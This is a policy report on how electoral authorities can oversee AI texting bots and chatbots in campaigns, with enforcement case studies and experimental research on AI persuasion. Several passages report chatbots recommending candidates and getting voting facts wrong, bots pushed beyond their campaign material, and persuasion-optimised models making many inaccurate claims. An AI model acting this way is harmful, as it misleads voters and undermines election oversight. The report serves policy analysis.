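# How electoral authorities can oversee AI agents and persuasion systems in campaigns

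## What electoral authorities enforce and how campaigns now use AI

An electoral authority is a public body that enforces campaign law, which governs how candidates and parties raise and spend money, publish material and behave during a campaign. Most of these rules date from when campaigns relied on speeches, visits to voters' homes, and printed or broadcast advertisements. An official could read a leaflet, find out who had paid for it and ask for the receipts. In the past few years, campaigns have begun to use artificial intelligence (AI) to converse privately with individual voters, and voters have begun to ask AI assistants about the candidates on their ballots. Neither kind of conversation leaves published material for officials to examine.

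### Three types of authority

Countries organise this work in three main ways. One is an independent commission, as in Britain. The Electoral Commission, set up in 2001, registers parties, publishes their accounts and donations, and can fine them when they fail to report. It answers to a committee of Members of Parliament and had 256 employees in July 2025. The police investigate most offences by individual candidates, and the Commission has no general power to judge whether a campaign's claims are true.

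Brazil's Superior Electoral Court heads a specialised branch of the judiciary that organises elections, issues binding rules before each one, hears complaints, and can order online content taken down or remove a winner from office.

The president nominates the six members of the US Federal Election Commission, and the Senate confirms them. No more than three may belong to the same party, and formal action takes four votes, so one party's commissioners cannot act alone. The commission enforces campaign finance law in elections for president and Congress. States run the voting and write their own rules for state offices, so the commission has no authority over races for governor or state judge.

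### What campaign law controls

Campaign law usually controls five things, though the mix differs from country to country.

The first is spending. Britain legally limits how much candidates, parties and third-party campaigners may spend. A third-party campaigner is a person or group that campaigns for or against candidates without being a candidate or party. The United States has set no spending limit for most federal candidates since the Supreme Court struck such limits down in 1976, and relies on public reporting instead.

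Donation rules set who may give to a campaign, how much, and what the campaign must publish about donations. They commonly bar foreign money. They also cover in-kind donations, which are gifts of goods or services such as free software.

An imprint is a notice on campaign material that identifies who produced it and on whose behalf. It helps voters judge the source and authorities find the person responsible.

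Conduct rules forbid bribery, intimidation and some forms of deception. British law, for example, makes it an offence to publish certain false statements about a candidate's personal character. Newer conduct rules cover deepfakes, which are AI-made or AI-altered audio, images or video that falsely show a real person saying or doing something. According to Deseret News, a Utah newspaper, 29 US states either ban political deepfakes or require campaigns to disclose the use of AI.

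Timing rules set when campaigning may start and must stop, and which months of spending count towards the limit. France bans campaign messages from the day before the vote.

Some countries also make one person responsible for all this on a candidate's behalf. Britain calls that person the election agent, a title unrelated to AI agents.

Electoral authorities share oversight of campaigns with other regulators. Data protection regulators oversee how campaigns collect and use personal details, including records of voters' political opinions. Platform regulators, such as the European Commission for the largest online services in the EU, can require companies to assess and reduce risks to elections. Telecoms regulators control calls and texts, and one of them handled the best-known AI case so far. In early 2024, voters in New Hampshire received automated calls that imitated President Joe Biden's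 voice and told them to skip the state's Democratic primary. The US Federal Communications Commission responded by ruling that calls with AI-generated voices are illegal without the recipient's consent. The ruling does not cover bots that communicate only by text.

### Three kinds of AI use

For an authority, the useful way to sort AI in elections is by who controls the system and what it does.

A persuasion system is an AI system that a campaign or its supporters use to change voters' views or turnout, usually through personalised messages or conversation. The campaign decides whom the system contacts and which candidate it favours, much as it would direct a team of paid callers.

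A general-purpose chatbot is a public AI assistant, such as ChatGPT, that answers voters' questions about elections but is not run by a campaign. The voter starts the conversation. The company that provides the chatbot usually has no declared side in the race and files no campaign accounts, so most campaign law does not apply to it.

An AI agent is an AI system that, once instructed, pursues a goal over many steps with little human involvement, for example by contacting voters, buying advertisements or running accounts. A texting bot is a persuasion system, and it is also an AI agent if it chooses which voters to contact, decides when to message them and revises its own approach.

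### How an AI texting campaign works

Persuasion systems have spread most visibly in text messaging. American campaigns turned to mass texting in 2020, when the pandemic made it harder to reach voters in person, and have used it so heavily that many recipients now ignore it. Companies that sell tools to campaigns present AI as the remedy, because a bot can reply to voters. Javaid (2026), in *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, a report for the US broadcaster NPR, described two of these companies, Convos and Vector Political. *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent*, an article in the trade magazine Campaigns & Elections, described Convos' method from the company's perspective.

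The campaign first provides the candidate's biography, platform, policies and events, and often past remarks and favourite talking points. It also chooses whom to text.

The voter then receives an opening message. Convos advises its clients to keep it to a sentence, an introduction and a question, since the aim is to get a reply. Eric Wilson, a Republican strategist who trains campaigns to use AI, told Javaid that a human writes and sends this first text in almost all cases. Campaigns & Elections reports that the AI agent sends the "starter texts". Both accounts may be right if a human writes the message and the software delivers it, but the difference matters to any authority that has to establish who addressed the voter.

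Once the voter replies, the bot takes over. Tom Carroll, the chief executive of Convos, said it responds within 30 seconds in any language. It also detects when someone wants the texts to stop. A voter can write to the same number at any time until election day and get an answer.

The vendor confines the bot to the campaign's own material. Carroll contrasted this with ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, which use large language models to create new content. The difference is smaller than that suggests, because a program that answers unforeseen questions in any language also has to compose its sentences. The restriction limits its sources but cannot guarantee each statement. Such systems usually give a language model a set of documents and an instruction to answer only from them, and the model sometimes goes beyond them. Nathan Rifkin, co-chief executive of Scale to Win, a texting company that serves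 progressive campaigns and has an interest in the older method, warned that users can lead a bot into saying "some pretty horrific things" in the candidate's voice. Bayar (2026), in *Political Campaigns Are Using Generative AI for Conversations with Voters*, an analysis for the Brennan Center, a US law and policy institute, warned that a bot could also make promises the campaign never endorsed.

Finally, campaigns collect data from the conversations. Convos reports the most common questions, concerns and frustrations, and the campaign uses them to shape later messages. Volunteers have always gathered a little of this information on doorsteps, but the bot gathers it in every exchange, and some voters share a great deal. Marty Santalucia, a partner at Vector Political, said that some people talk to his company's bot for hours.

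### How much AI texting happened in 2026

Nearly all the available figures come from the vendors, and by those figures the business is young and growing. Convos worked with 10 campaigns in 2025. It aimed for more than 100 in 2026 and had signed about half that number by July. According to Santalucia, Vector Political had sent 2.5 million texts and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations by July.

That comes to about one conversation for every hundred texts. Santalucia said that 5 to 10 per cent of people respond, and that 10 to 20 per cent of those exchange ten or more texts. If each text had gone to a different person, 125,000 to 250,000 people would have replied, so his 20,000 to 30,000 "conversations" are probably only the longer exchanges. No authority or outside researcher has a standard definition for comparing vendors' totals.

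The best-documented single case is Wisconsin's state Supreme Court election in April 2026, first reported in Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026). Defend Our Courts, a group that backed the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor, hired Convos after its co-founder saw that most residents were still undecided less than two months before the vote. The group sent messages supporting Taylor to voters it had identified as undecided. One message introduced the sender as "a virtual assistant" and offered to explain Taylor's record. Defend Our Courts told the station that more than 1.1 million people received texts and over 10,000 responded.

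Deseret News gave a similar total but described it as 10,000 conversations over less than three weeks. A response isn't necessarily a conversation, since someone may write back only to say "stop". By either count, fewer than 1% of recipients engaged. Taylor won by a wide margin, so the result doesn't show whether the bot changed any votes.

The case also shows that such a system can promote a candidate without being run by the candidate's campaign. Defend Our Courts was a third-party campaigner, and Taylor's spokesperson told Wisconsin Public Radio that her campaign "can't control the activity of outside groups". The race was for a state office, so the Federal Election Commission had no part in it.

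By the autumn, some candidates who dislike AI had also adopted the practice. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) profiled Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for the US House in West Virginia, who described himself as "personally pretty against AI" and had drafted a proposal to restrict new data centres. His team still used AI chatbots to text voters, a decision he called probably the most complicated of his campaign.

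Consultants generally say that Republicans adopt AI faster than Democrats, yet the Wisconsin and West Virginia cases both come from the Democratic side. This may reflect which campaigns agree to talk. Vendors told Javaid that their clients are reluctant to disclose their use of AI, partly to protect a competitive advantage and partly because nobody knows how voters will react. Any count based on press reports is therefore too low, by an unknown amount.

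### Voters who ask a chatbot

Far more people encounter AI in an election by opening a chatbot themselves. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes an hours-long session that Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia, had with ChatGPT about his ballot. The chatbot listed the races, then compared the candidates against principles Johnson gave it. It said it should not tell him how to vote but would weigh the evidence by criteria he chose. Other voters used chatbots to research minor races with little news coverage or to check viral claims. In California's primary, which had 61 candidates for governor, one voter uploaded his whole ballot to Claude, Anthropic's chatbot.

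Estimates of how many people use AI to learn about candidates depend on the question asked. In October, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) presented a poll by the research centre AP-NORC, in which 21 per cent of US adults had used AI, or planned to, to learn about a candidate or ballot issue. In May, the polling firm Change Research surveyed 1,892 people, weighted to match registered voters. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (Caucus AI, 2026) reports that 15 per cent said they were likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates, compared with 68 per cent for news articles and 57 per cent for candidates' own websites. Higher Ground Labs (2026), which invests in campaign technology for the Democratic side, quoted the same 15 per cent after an event at which Caucus AI spoke, so both figures probably come from the same poll. Change Research found its respondents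 through online advertisements and text messages, which may favour people at ease with technology.

Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), a March survey of 1,000 adults, found that about 56 per cent never use chatbots to learn about politics and 63 per cent were uncomfortable with letting one help them choose a candidate. A fair estimate for the midterms is that between one in seven and one in five adults consulted a chatbot about the candidates or meant to. None of these polls measured how many people followed a chatbot's advice.

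Chatbots' answers varied in quality. Practitioners who monitored them during the California primary told Higher Ground Labs that the leading models listed the candidates for governor well and picked up news within hours when they searched the web. Without a search, some discussed a candidate's 2020 presidential run but not his current run for governor. Just before the November vote, NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) reported that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong and recommending candidates.

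Higher Ground Labs advises campaigns to put accurate, substantial text in the sources chatbots rely on, such as official candidate statements, the political encyclopedia Ballotpedia and local news sites. The state's page of candidate statements was among the most frequently cited sources in the California monitoring, although only one of the four candidates for governor the practitioners tracked had submitted a statement. A campaign can therefore influence a general-purpose chatbot without running any AI system of its own.

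### What is common and what is still rare

Campaigns use AI mostly for routine office work, such as drafting fundraising appeals, summarising notes from doorstep visits and searching opponents' financial records. Estimates of daily use vary widely. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common*, drawing on a 2026 survey by the American Association of Political Consultants, reported that just over a third of consultants used AI daily and 59 per cent used it at least weekly. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI*, published in April 2026 and citing the same association, reported daily use by 64 per cent of Republican consultants and 49 per cent of Democratic ones. Higher Ground Labs quoted a survey in which 87 per cent of campaigners and strategists used AI every day. These figures cannot all describe the same population, but they all indicate that regular use is now normal among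 campaign professionals.

AI-made advertisements are also well established, though only 15 per cent of consultants in the association's survey called creative content a valuable use of AI. In the Texas Senate race, Ken Paxton's campaign paid for an AI-generated clip of his rival John Cornyn dancing with a Democrat, and disclosed the use of AI in small print. Cornyn's campaign responded in March with a wholly AI-generated video that carried no notice. Because these advertisements are public, they are easier to police than text conversations.

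Of the many hundreds of campaigns that send ordinary texts, dozens have bought AI texting. Voice calls by bots are rarer. *AI and the Future of American Politics*, an October 2025 essay on Schneier on Security, dates the first conversational AI caller in a congressional campaign to 2023, when Shamaine Daniels used one in Pennsylvania. In April 2026, a Republican operative told Axios that persuasion calls by AI agents were still to come.

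Fully autonomous campaigning, in which an AI agent chooses its own targets, buys advertisements and changes its message without staff approval, remained rare in 2026. Convos' clients still chose the audience and supplied the material. Republican strategists used large numbers of AI agents through Aaru, a company that builds simulated voters for campaigns to poll, but those agents never contact real people.

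Going further is getting cheaper, however. In California, a congressional campaign's two-person engineering team built its own system for canvassing, phone banking and data analysis, and used it to place 1.5 million calls. The team also connected the database to Claude so that any staff member could query it in plain language. Higher Ground Labs received more than 50 applications when it invited startups to propose AI agents for campaign work. It plans to try the best agents in 2026 races and expand their use for 2028.

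## Why enforcement has failed on digital platforms

Campaigns moved onto Facebook, YouTube and TikTok long before they used AI to talk to voters, so electoral authorities already have about ten years' experience with campaigning that outsiders cannot easily see. In each of the four cases below, from Britain, Romania, the United States and the EU, a rule on money or disclosure existed but achieved much less than its drafters intended.

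### Vote Leave's undeclared spending

In Britain's 2016 referendum on EU membership, the lead campaign on each side could legally spend up to £7 million. Campaigners not registered with the Electoral Commission could spend up to £10,000 each. If another group spent money under a common plan with a lead campaign, the lead campaign had to count that spending as its own. Without this rule, a campaign could escape its limit by paying friendly groups to buy its advertisements.

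Vote Leave, the lead campaign for leaving the EU, funded a purchase of more than £675,000 by BeLeave, a small youth group founded by Darren Grimes. BeLeave spent the money with AggregateIQ, a Canadian data firm that placed targeted advertisements on Facebook and also worked for Vote Leave. The Journal noted from the Electoral Commission's findings that BeLeave had never registered, and the sum was over 67 times what an unregistered group could spend. Irish Legal News' *Pro-Brexit campaign fined £61,000* reported the Commission's conclusion that Vote Leave should have declared the sum, which put it almost £500,000 over its own limit. According to Queen Mary University of London's *Dr Caroline Morris discusses the Electoral Commision's investigation into Vote Leave*, Vote Leave also misreported £234,501 of the spending it did declare.

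Vote Leave had reported the payments as donations, and the Commission looked into them without finding a breach before it reopened the matter in November 2017. Its eventual findings came after a joint investigation by the Observer and Channel 4 News, which described the outcome in *Vote Leave campaign referred to police for breaking electoral law*. The advertisements took longer to become public. Facebook gave copies to a parliamentary committee, which published them in July 2018, and most people then saw for the first time what the campaign had shown to selected voters two years earlier.

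The Commission could fine campaigns and, once it had opened an investigation, demand documents. Bob Posner, then its director of political finance, complained that Vote Leave had contested its right to investigate, refused to provide anyone for interview and handed over evidence only when legally compelled, according to Sharecast's *Vote Leave fined, referred to police over spending rules breach*. The Commission announced its findings on 17 July 2018, almost 25 months after the vote, fining Vote Leave £61,000 and referring the case to the police. The law capped fines at £20,000 per offence, so the total must cover at least four offences, yet it was less than 1 per cent of the campaign's spending limit. The government has since proposed raising the cap to £500,000.

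The Commission also penalised Grimes and David Banks of Veterans for Britain on the same day, and Vote Leave went to court that October (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, 2022). Vote Leave dropped its appeal against the fine in 2019 and paid. A county court overturned Grimes's fine the same year, and in 2020 the Metropolitan Police closed its inquiry without charging anyone.

Enforcement has since shrunk. According to a March 2026 briefing by Spotlight on Corruption, a British anti-corruption charity, the Commission concluded 132 investigations in 2019/20 and 14 in 2024/25, and the fines it imposed fell from £90,580 to £7,450. Britain held fewer major votes in the later years, and in 2019 the Commission chose to put more effort into helping campaigners comply. The charity also thinks political backlash against the referendum investigations may have played a part. The decline could reflect better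 compliance rather than timidity, though the 2024 general election seems to have led to remarkably few cases.

### Romania's annulled election

Romanian candidates must report their campaign spending, and election material must carry a code identifying the campaign behind it. Călin Georgescu, whom ANSA's *EU probes TikTok over Romanian presidential elections* (2024) described as pro-Russian and far-right, reported spending nothing. On 24 November 2024 he won the first round of the presidential election, although most polls had placed him well behind the leaders. Videos promoting him had spread across TikTok, which officially refuses political advertising.

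A candidate whose supporters post for free could truthfully report spending nothing, but the financial accounts Georgescu submitted could not show whether somebody had paid his supporters. Romania's intelligence services briefed the Supreme Defence Council on 28 November, four days after the vote, and the president declassified their files on 4 December. The files described about 25,000 TikTok accounts that had become highly active in the last two weeks of the campaign, and one user who had given people promoting Georgescu $381,000 within a month.

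By then the electoral authorities had no proportionate remedy left. Removing videos would not have changed the first-round result, and a fine would have meant little to a campaign that declared no spending. On 6 December the Constitutional Court annulled the first round, two days before the run-off and after some Romanians abroad had started voting in it. Prosecutors opened a criminal case against Georgescu in February 2025, partly over his campaign finance declarations. The authorities barred him from the new election, held that May.

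The annulment has serious critics. The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, concluded in January 2025 that a court should not annul an election on classified intelligence alone. It is also less clear than early accounts suggested who organised the promotion. Snoop, a Romanian investigative outlet, reported in December 2024 that tax inspectors had traced the money behind one influencer campaign to the National Liberal Party, a mainstream rival whose paid messages ended up helping Georgescu. An authority that assumed foreign actors were behind every suspicious account would have missed this domestic funding.

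The European Commission took up the platform's side of the case under the Digital Services Act, the EU law that gives it powers over the largest platforms. It moved quickly at first. On 5 December 2024 it ordered TikTok to preserve data (Romania Insider, *EC opens proceedings against TikTok for election risks after Romanian presidential elections*), and on 17 December it opened formal proceedings (European Commission, *Commission opens formal proceedings against TikTok on election risks*, 2024). The proceedings cover TikTok's recommendation system, including the risk that networks of fake or automated accounts exploit it, and TikTok's policies on political advertising and paid political content (SCL, *European Commission opens formal proceedings against TikTok on election risks*, 2024).

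Nearly two years later, the European Commission was still collecting evidence on TikTok. On 8 October 2026 its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said the Commission had agreed a working framework with TikTok and was asking it for large amounts of information, and that other European elections might supply further evidence (DailyBusiness.ro, *Comisia Europeană anchetează TikTok în contextul alegerilor din România*, 2026). He put the maximum fine at 6 per cent of global turnover. TikTok said in April 2025 that it had removed six covert influence networks aimed at Romanians during 2024.

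The Commission has moved faster against TikTok on other subjects. On 6 November 2026 it announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's main feed breaches the same law by drawing users into streams of harmful content (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*). That finding concerns mental health, not elections. One likely reason it came faster is that investigators can test how a feed behaves on any day, whereas the Romanian case requires them to reconstruct a few weeks of activity in the autumn of 2024.

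### Tied votes and missing commissioners in the United States

American law requires many political advertisements to carry a disclaimer, the US term for an imprint, but it exempts items too small to hold one. In 2011 Facebook asked the Federal Election Commission (FEC) whether the exemption covered its short text advertisements. On 15 June commissioners split 3–3 on both draft answers they voted on, according to an FEC letter. The commission therefore closed the request without issuing an opinion, as the FEC's *AOR 2011-09 (Facebook)* (2011) records. Facebook's representative told the meeting that none of its advertisements carried disclaimers at the time.

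Through the 2012 and 2016 presidential elections, the FEC had not settled whether Facebook advertisements needed disclaimers. In 2017 Facebook disclosed that accounts linked to Russia had bought thousands of advertisements on American political topics, and that December the FEC held that certain Facebook advertisements need disclaimers. According to a law firm's note, *FEC Concludes Certain Facebook Ads Require Disclaimers* (2018), the opinion covered only the formats in the request, and most unpaid online communication remained exempt from disclaimer and reporting rules.

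How often the FEC deadlocks is disputed. In *Supplemental Responses* (2023), three Republican commissioners, Cooksey, Dickerson and Trainor, gave a congressional committee figures on the 451 enforcement cases that the FEC had discussed in closed session since April 2019 and finished by May 2023. In 289 of them (64 per cent), there was at least one vote in which no position won the support of four commissioners. In 64 cases (14 per cent), every vote split except the one to close the file.

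The three argued that even these numbers overstate the deadlock. Commissioners sometimes propose motions they expect to lose, to put a view on record, and the count leaves out 168 easier cases that the FEC settled by written vote. Including those cases lowers the shares to 46.7 and 10.3 per cent. Holman and Winchester took a much harsher view in *Roiled in Partisan Deadlock, Federal Election Commission Is Failing*, written for the advocacy group Public Citizen in 2019, arguing that the partisan split had largely stopped the agency from doing its job.

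The commissioners are right about ordinary complaints, since complete deadlock affects roughly one case in ten. But a tie on a new question can have much wider effects than that average reflects. The 3–3 votes on Facebook counted as one failed request, yet they left a whole advertising market without an answer for six years.

Vacant seats on the Federal Election Commission (FEC) do more damage than tied votes. In *Federal Election Commission*, a report for the Congressional Research Service, Garrett (2025) explains that the agency needs four members in office to hold hearings, write rules or make enforcement decisions. Three members left between January and April 2025. One resigned to work for the vice-president, President Donald Trump dismissed the Democratic chair, Ellen Weintraub, who disputes his power to do so, and a third stepped down at the end of his term. A fourth resigned that October,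 leaving two Democrats. Staff kept publishing campaign accounts, and the Department of Justice could still prosecute crimes, but civil enforcement stopped. The FEC (2026) reported no closed cases and no penalties between October and December 2025, compared with 148 closed cases in the previous fiscal year.

This was the FEC's fourth period without a quorum since 2008 and by far the longest. It covered the whole 2026 midterm campaign, including the race in which Ace Parsi's team used chatbots to text West Virginians. The FEC also lacked a quorum for all but about six weeks of 2020, including the day of the presidential election.

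The FEC was close to regaining its quorum in early December 2026. Trump had nominated two Republican lawyers, Ashley Stow and Andrew Woodson, in February. A Senate committee approved them on party lines on 1 December (Greenwood, 2026, *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote*), and the full Senate scheduled its vote for the evening of 7 December. Greenwood (2026), in *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote*, thought confirmation likely. Before the vote, the reform group Issue One prepared a statement, *Federal Election Commission Back in Business After 19 Months*, that treated the quorum as already restored.

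Confirmation would give the FEC two Republicans and two Democrats. All four would have to agree on every decision, a stricter condition than a full six-member commission faces. They would also start with a depleted staff and more than 300 pending enforcement matters, about a third of them close to the five-year deadline for civil penalties.

### Advertising archives and the end of political advertising on Meta and Google

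After the Russian purchases came to light, the large platforms tried to make political advertising visible through ad libraries, public archives of political advertisements, their buyers and their cost. Facebook and Google opened theirs in 2018. The libraries were voluntary in most countries and depended on the platforms recognising political advertisements. Advertisers were supposed to declare these advertisements, and the platforms' checks were supposed to catch those who did not.

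*An Audit of Facebook's Political Ad Policy Enforcement* (Le Pochat and colleagues, 2022) tested those checks on 33.8 million advertisements from about 215,000 advertisers, collected around the 2020 US election. Worldwide, Facebook missed 61 per cent more undeclared political advertisements than it caught. In the United States, 55 per cent of the advertisements it flagged were not political. Some countries had miss rates up to 53 times the American rate. When Facebook temporarily banned political advertising in the United States after the election, some advertisers continued without declaring their advertisements.

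The audit covers Facebook in 2020 and 2021, so its error rates are weak evidence of how the platform performs now. Its finding about the political archive is less dated. Ads that Facebook failed to recognise as political were missing from the archive, and an authority that relied on the archive could not tell from it that anything was missing.

The EU replaced voluntary disclosure with a regulation on the transparency and targeting of political advertising, which has applied in full since 10 October 2025. Each political advertisement must carry a label and a notice stating who paid for it, how much they paid, which election it concerns and whether the sponsor used targeting. Advertisers may target people online only with personal data that they supplied themselves and explicitly agreed to have used for political advertising. Sponsors from outside the EU may not advertise in the three months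 before a vote, and fines can reach 6 per cent of turnover.

The two largest sellers left the market before the rules took effect. Google announced in November 2024 that it would stop carrying political advertisements in the EU, and Meta made the same announcement in July 2025. Google objected that the definition of political advertising was too broad and that it lacked reliable data on local elections. Meta called the requirements unworkable. Both companies are large and already ran ad archives, so there is some reason to doubt that they were unable to comply. But a broad definition combined with fines of that size does make a small line of business unattractive. Google had already stopped carrying political advertisements in Canada in 2019 and in Brazil in 2024.

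The exit also left researchers without part of the historical record. Liz Carolan, who studies online campaigning in Ireland, reported in September 2025 that Google had removed seven years of EU political advertisements from its public archive. The Digital Services Act still requires Meta to list every current advertisement in the EU, but those general listings do not show what an advertiser spent.

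This makes it hard to follow what campaigns did next, and most of the evidence comes from journalists. Some campaigns tried to keep advertising, and reporters and researchers in Hungary and the Netherlands kept finding political advertisements on Facebook after the ban. Others relied more on unpaid posts, influencers and organised supporters. Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, had been among the EU's biggest buyers of political advertising on Facebook. It had already begun in 2025 to recruit sympathisers into online groups that spread its messages.

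Unpaid political posts can also be anonymous. Shortly before the Dutch election of October 2025, the newspaper de Volkskrant revealed that two members of parliament from Geert Wilders' party ran a Facebook page that published AI-generated images of his rival Frans Timmermans. Wilders apologised. Advertising rules did not apply because nobody had bought an advertisement. Meta and Google still offer Europeans general-purpose chatbots that will discuss the same elections.

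The regulation may still apply to some AI conversations. Its definition of political advertising includes messages that a party produces in-house and sends by any means, so it would plausibly cover a party's own persuasion system. It does not clearly cover a chatbot that answers a voter's question without acting for any candidate.

### What AI conversation changes

Six causes recur in these cases, and AI affects them differently.

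AI persuasion systems clearly make the problem of private targeting worse. Hardly anyone outside the intended audience saw Vote Leave's Facebook advertisements while it was still possible to challenge them. But each advertisement was a fixed text, so one recipient with a screenshot could have shown a reporter what thousands of others had received. A persuasion system writes its replies separately for each voter, so a screenshot proves only one exchange. This is partly offset by software's ability to store every conversation in full. An authority with the right to demand those transcripts could know more about AI canvassing than it ever knew about human canvassing.

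Authorities depended on companies for data in all the online cases, and British law makes this problem worse. The Electoral Commission can compel a company it does not regulate to hand over information only after opening an investigation, which requires reasonable grounds to suspect an offence. Spotlight on Corruption quotes the Commission's complaint that opening a case takes clear evidence, "but we can't always obtain that in the first place". Authorities will find it harder to notice breaches involving campaign chatbots, because the records are spread over many small vendors, none of which has to run a public archive. A breach may be easier to prove where a campaign builds its own system, as the two engineers in California did, because the records then belong to a body the authority already regulates.

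AI could make delays in enforcement worse or better. A campaign can change a bot's instructions overnight, whereas an advertisement stays as it was, so after two years nobody may be able to reproduce what the bot told voters in the final week. If the transcripts survive, the obstacle is the time needed to read them. One official would need about 500 hours to read the 10,000 or so exchanges in the Wisconsin court election, at three minutes each. AI tools could sort them in far less time and leave staff to check a sample, so delay is the cause of failure that AI is most likely to ease, provided somebody has kept the records.

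Language models make foreign campaigning cheaper because a group no longer needs staff who write the language well to hold long conversations with voters. They also remove the clumsy phrasing that used to give some of these operations away. The Electoral Commission cannot use its investigative powers on anyone outside the UK, such as AggregateIQ, which was in Canada. Telecoms companies and platforms can still trace the phone numbers or accounts that operators need, so most of the remaining defence depends on them rather than on electoral authorities. Romania's complicated funding trail suggests that even with this tracing, it will often be unclear who is responsible.

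Statutes set the small penalties, and AI leaves them largely unchanged. A £20,000 maximum applies whether the breach involves an undeclared advertisement or chatbot.

AI gives FEC commissioners from rival parties more to disagree about. They may have to decide whether each message from a bot needs its own disclaimer, or when a cheap AI service counts as an in-kind donation, and a 2–2 split on either question would leave current practice in place. ClickZ's *Facebook Gets No Decision from FEC on Ad Disclaimers* reported that Facebook's representative had suggested in 2011 that the FEC approve what was already happening in the company's advertisements. The commissioners' tied vote had much the same result for the next six years.

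## How far AI persuasion changes votes

An electoral authority with few investigators has to decide how much time to spend on AI persuasion. That depends on how much a conversation with a persuasion system moves a voter and on how many voters have such conversations. Large experiments have found that the effect is substantial. Far fewer studies have measured how many voters have these conversations, and the results so far suggest that the number is small.

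### What one conversation does

In the largest study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with British adults who take online surveys for pay. Participants rated a political statement from 0 to 100, exchanged two to ten messages with one of 19 language models, and rated the statement again. The researchers instructed the model to argue for one side of an issue from a list of about 700. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The researchers first reported 76,977 participants. The version in the journal Science has a little over 42,000, according to Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, probably because it counts each person once.

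A typical conversation lasted nine minutes and moved opinion by about 9 points towards the position the model argued for. It was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. One month after talking to OpenAI's GPT-4o, participants retained 36 to 42 per cent of the initial shift.

Those were policy questions, and opinions of candidates are harder to change. In a December 2025 Nature paper, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues randomly assigned people to talk to an AI that supported one of the leading candidates before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. The American experiment had more than 2,000 participants and shifted preferences by a couple of points out of 100, Scientific American reported. According to Argyle's commentary in Science, *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, the effect was weakest in the United States, and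 the AI moved only people who opposed the candidate it promoted. Nature Asia (2025) cautioned that the effect might not carry over to a real campaign, because participants knew the AI would try to persuade them.

A political advertisement usually has an effect of less than a couple of percentage points. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared advertisements with AI conversations in two experiments with 19,145 online participants. A video of up to a minute, in which a human advocate argued for letting unauthorised immigrants pay in-state college fees, raised support for the policy by 13.5 percentage points. Conversations with four AI models raised it by an average of 20.3 points. A similar comparison with an older model had found no significant difference, so the advantage over advertisements is recent.

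AI also persuades better than skilled people, at least in writing. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared several models with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who had chosen the topics and done about eight hours of paid research. The models moved opinion 4.6 points further. Without limits on length or speed, the AI's replies averaged 294 words. When the researchers held it to the debaters' length and speed, about 50 words sent after about 90 seconds, it only tied with the debaters, who had by then had extra coaching.

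Few people will read 300-word campaign texts. A bot that keeps to normal message length loses most of its advantage over a good human volunteer, but it can still hold thousands of conversations at once.

### What makes a system more persuasive

In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues varied the model's size, its training, its instructions and the information it had about the participant.

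Larger models were moderately more persuasive, with a tenfold increase in the computing power used to build a model adding about 1.6 points. Later training could matter more, since two versions of GPT-4o of the same size, released seven months apart, differed by 3.5 points.

The researchers also trained models for persuasion. They used 56,283 earlier conversations to teach a second model to predict which reply would change someone's mind. The system then drafted at least a dozen replies each time and sent the highest-scoring one. This raised the persuasive effect of freely downloadable models by 2.3 points. A small one, Llama 3.1 8B, rose from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o. A model of that size can run on a laptop, so a group that wants a persuasive bot doesn't need a large provider's product or permission.

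The most effective instruction, to offer many facts and pieces of evidence, produced a 10.6-point shift, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Each extra checkable claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. Techniques from campaign psychology, such as appealing to the voter's moral values, did worse than the plain instruction. However, when Chen and colleagues reused the instruction to offer facts, it made Claude and Grok more persuasive but OpenAI's models markedly less persuasive.

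Personalisation added only 0.4 points on average, and never more than 1. The researchers gave the model the participant's starting opinion and reasons, and in some versions their age, party and ideology. They also trained models on such data. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly better than a generic one. This is probably because the model already responds to each voter's objections in conversation, so knowing the voter's age or party adds little. Campaigns still gain from data on whom to contact, such as lists of undecided voters, but the experiments did not test that use.

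The models became less accurate as they became more persuasive. Across all conditions, 81 per cent of their claims were accurate. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to rely on facts, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift opinion by 15.9 points and make 22 checkable claims per conversation, 30 per cent of them inaccurate. The average condition produced fewer than six claims, 16 per cent of them inaccurate.

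Falsehoods do not seem to make a model more persuasive. One model explicitly told to make facts up told more falsehoods but was no more persuasive. David Rand, an author of both the Science and Nature papers, told Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth". More likely, a model pushed to supply many facts starts to run out of good ones. In the three-country election study, accuracy also differed between the sides, even though the researchers had told every model to be truthful. Two campaigns could therefore use the same software with the same instructions and mislead voters to different degrees.

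### Why scale points are not votes

If AI persuasion shifts support for a candidate by an average of 3 points on a 100-point scale, the share of people who change their vote depends on how many start near the middle, and isn't necessarily 3 per cent. Someone who moves from 20 to 30 still votes against the candidate, while someone who moves from 49 to 52 may switch. A modest average shift can change many answers about an obscure policy, because many people start near the middle, but most of the movement has no effect on the result of a contest between two well-known parties, where few people do.

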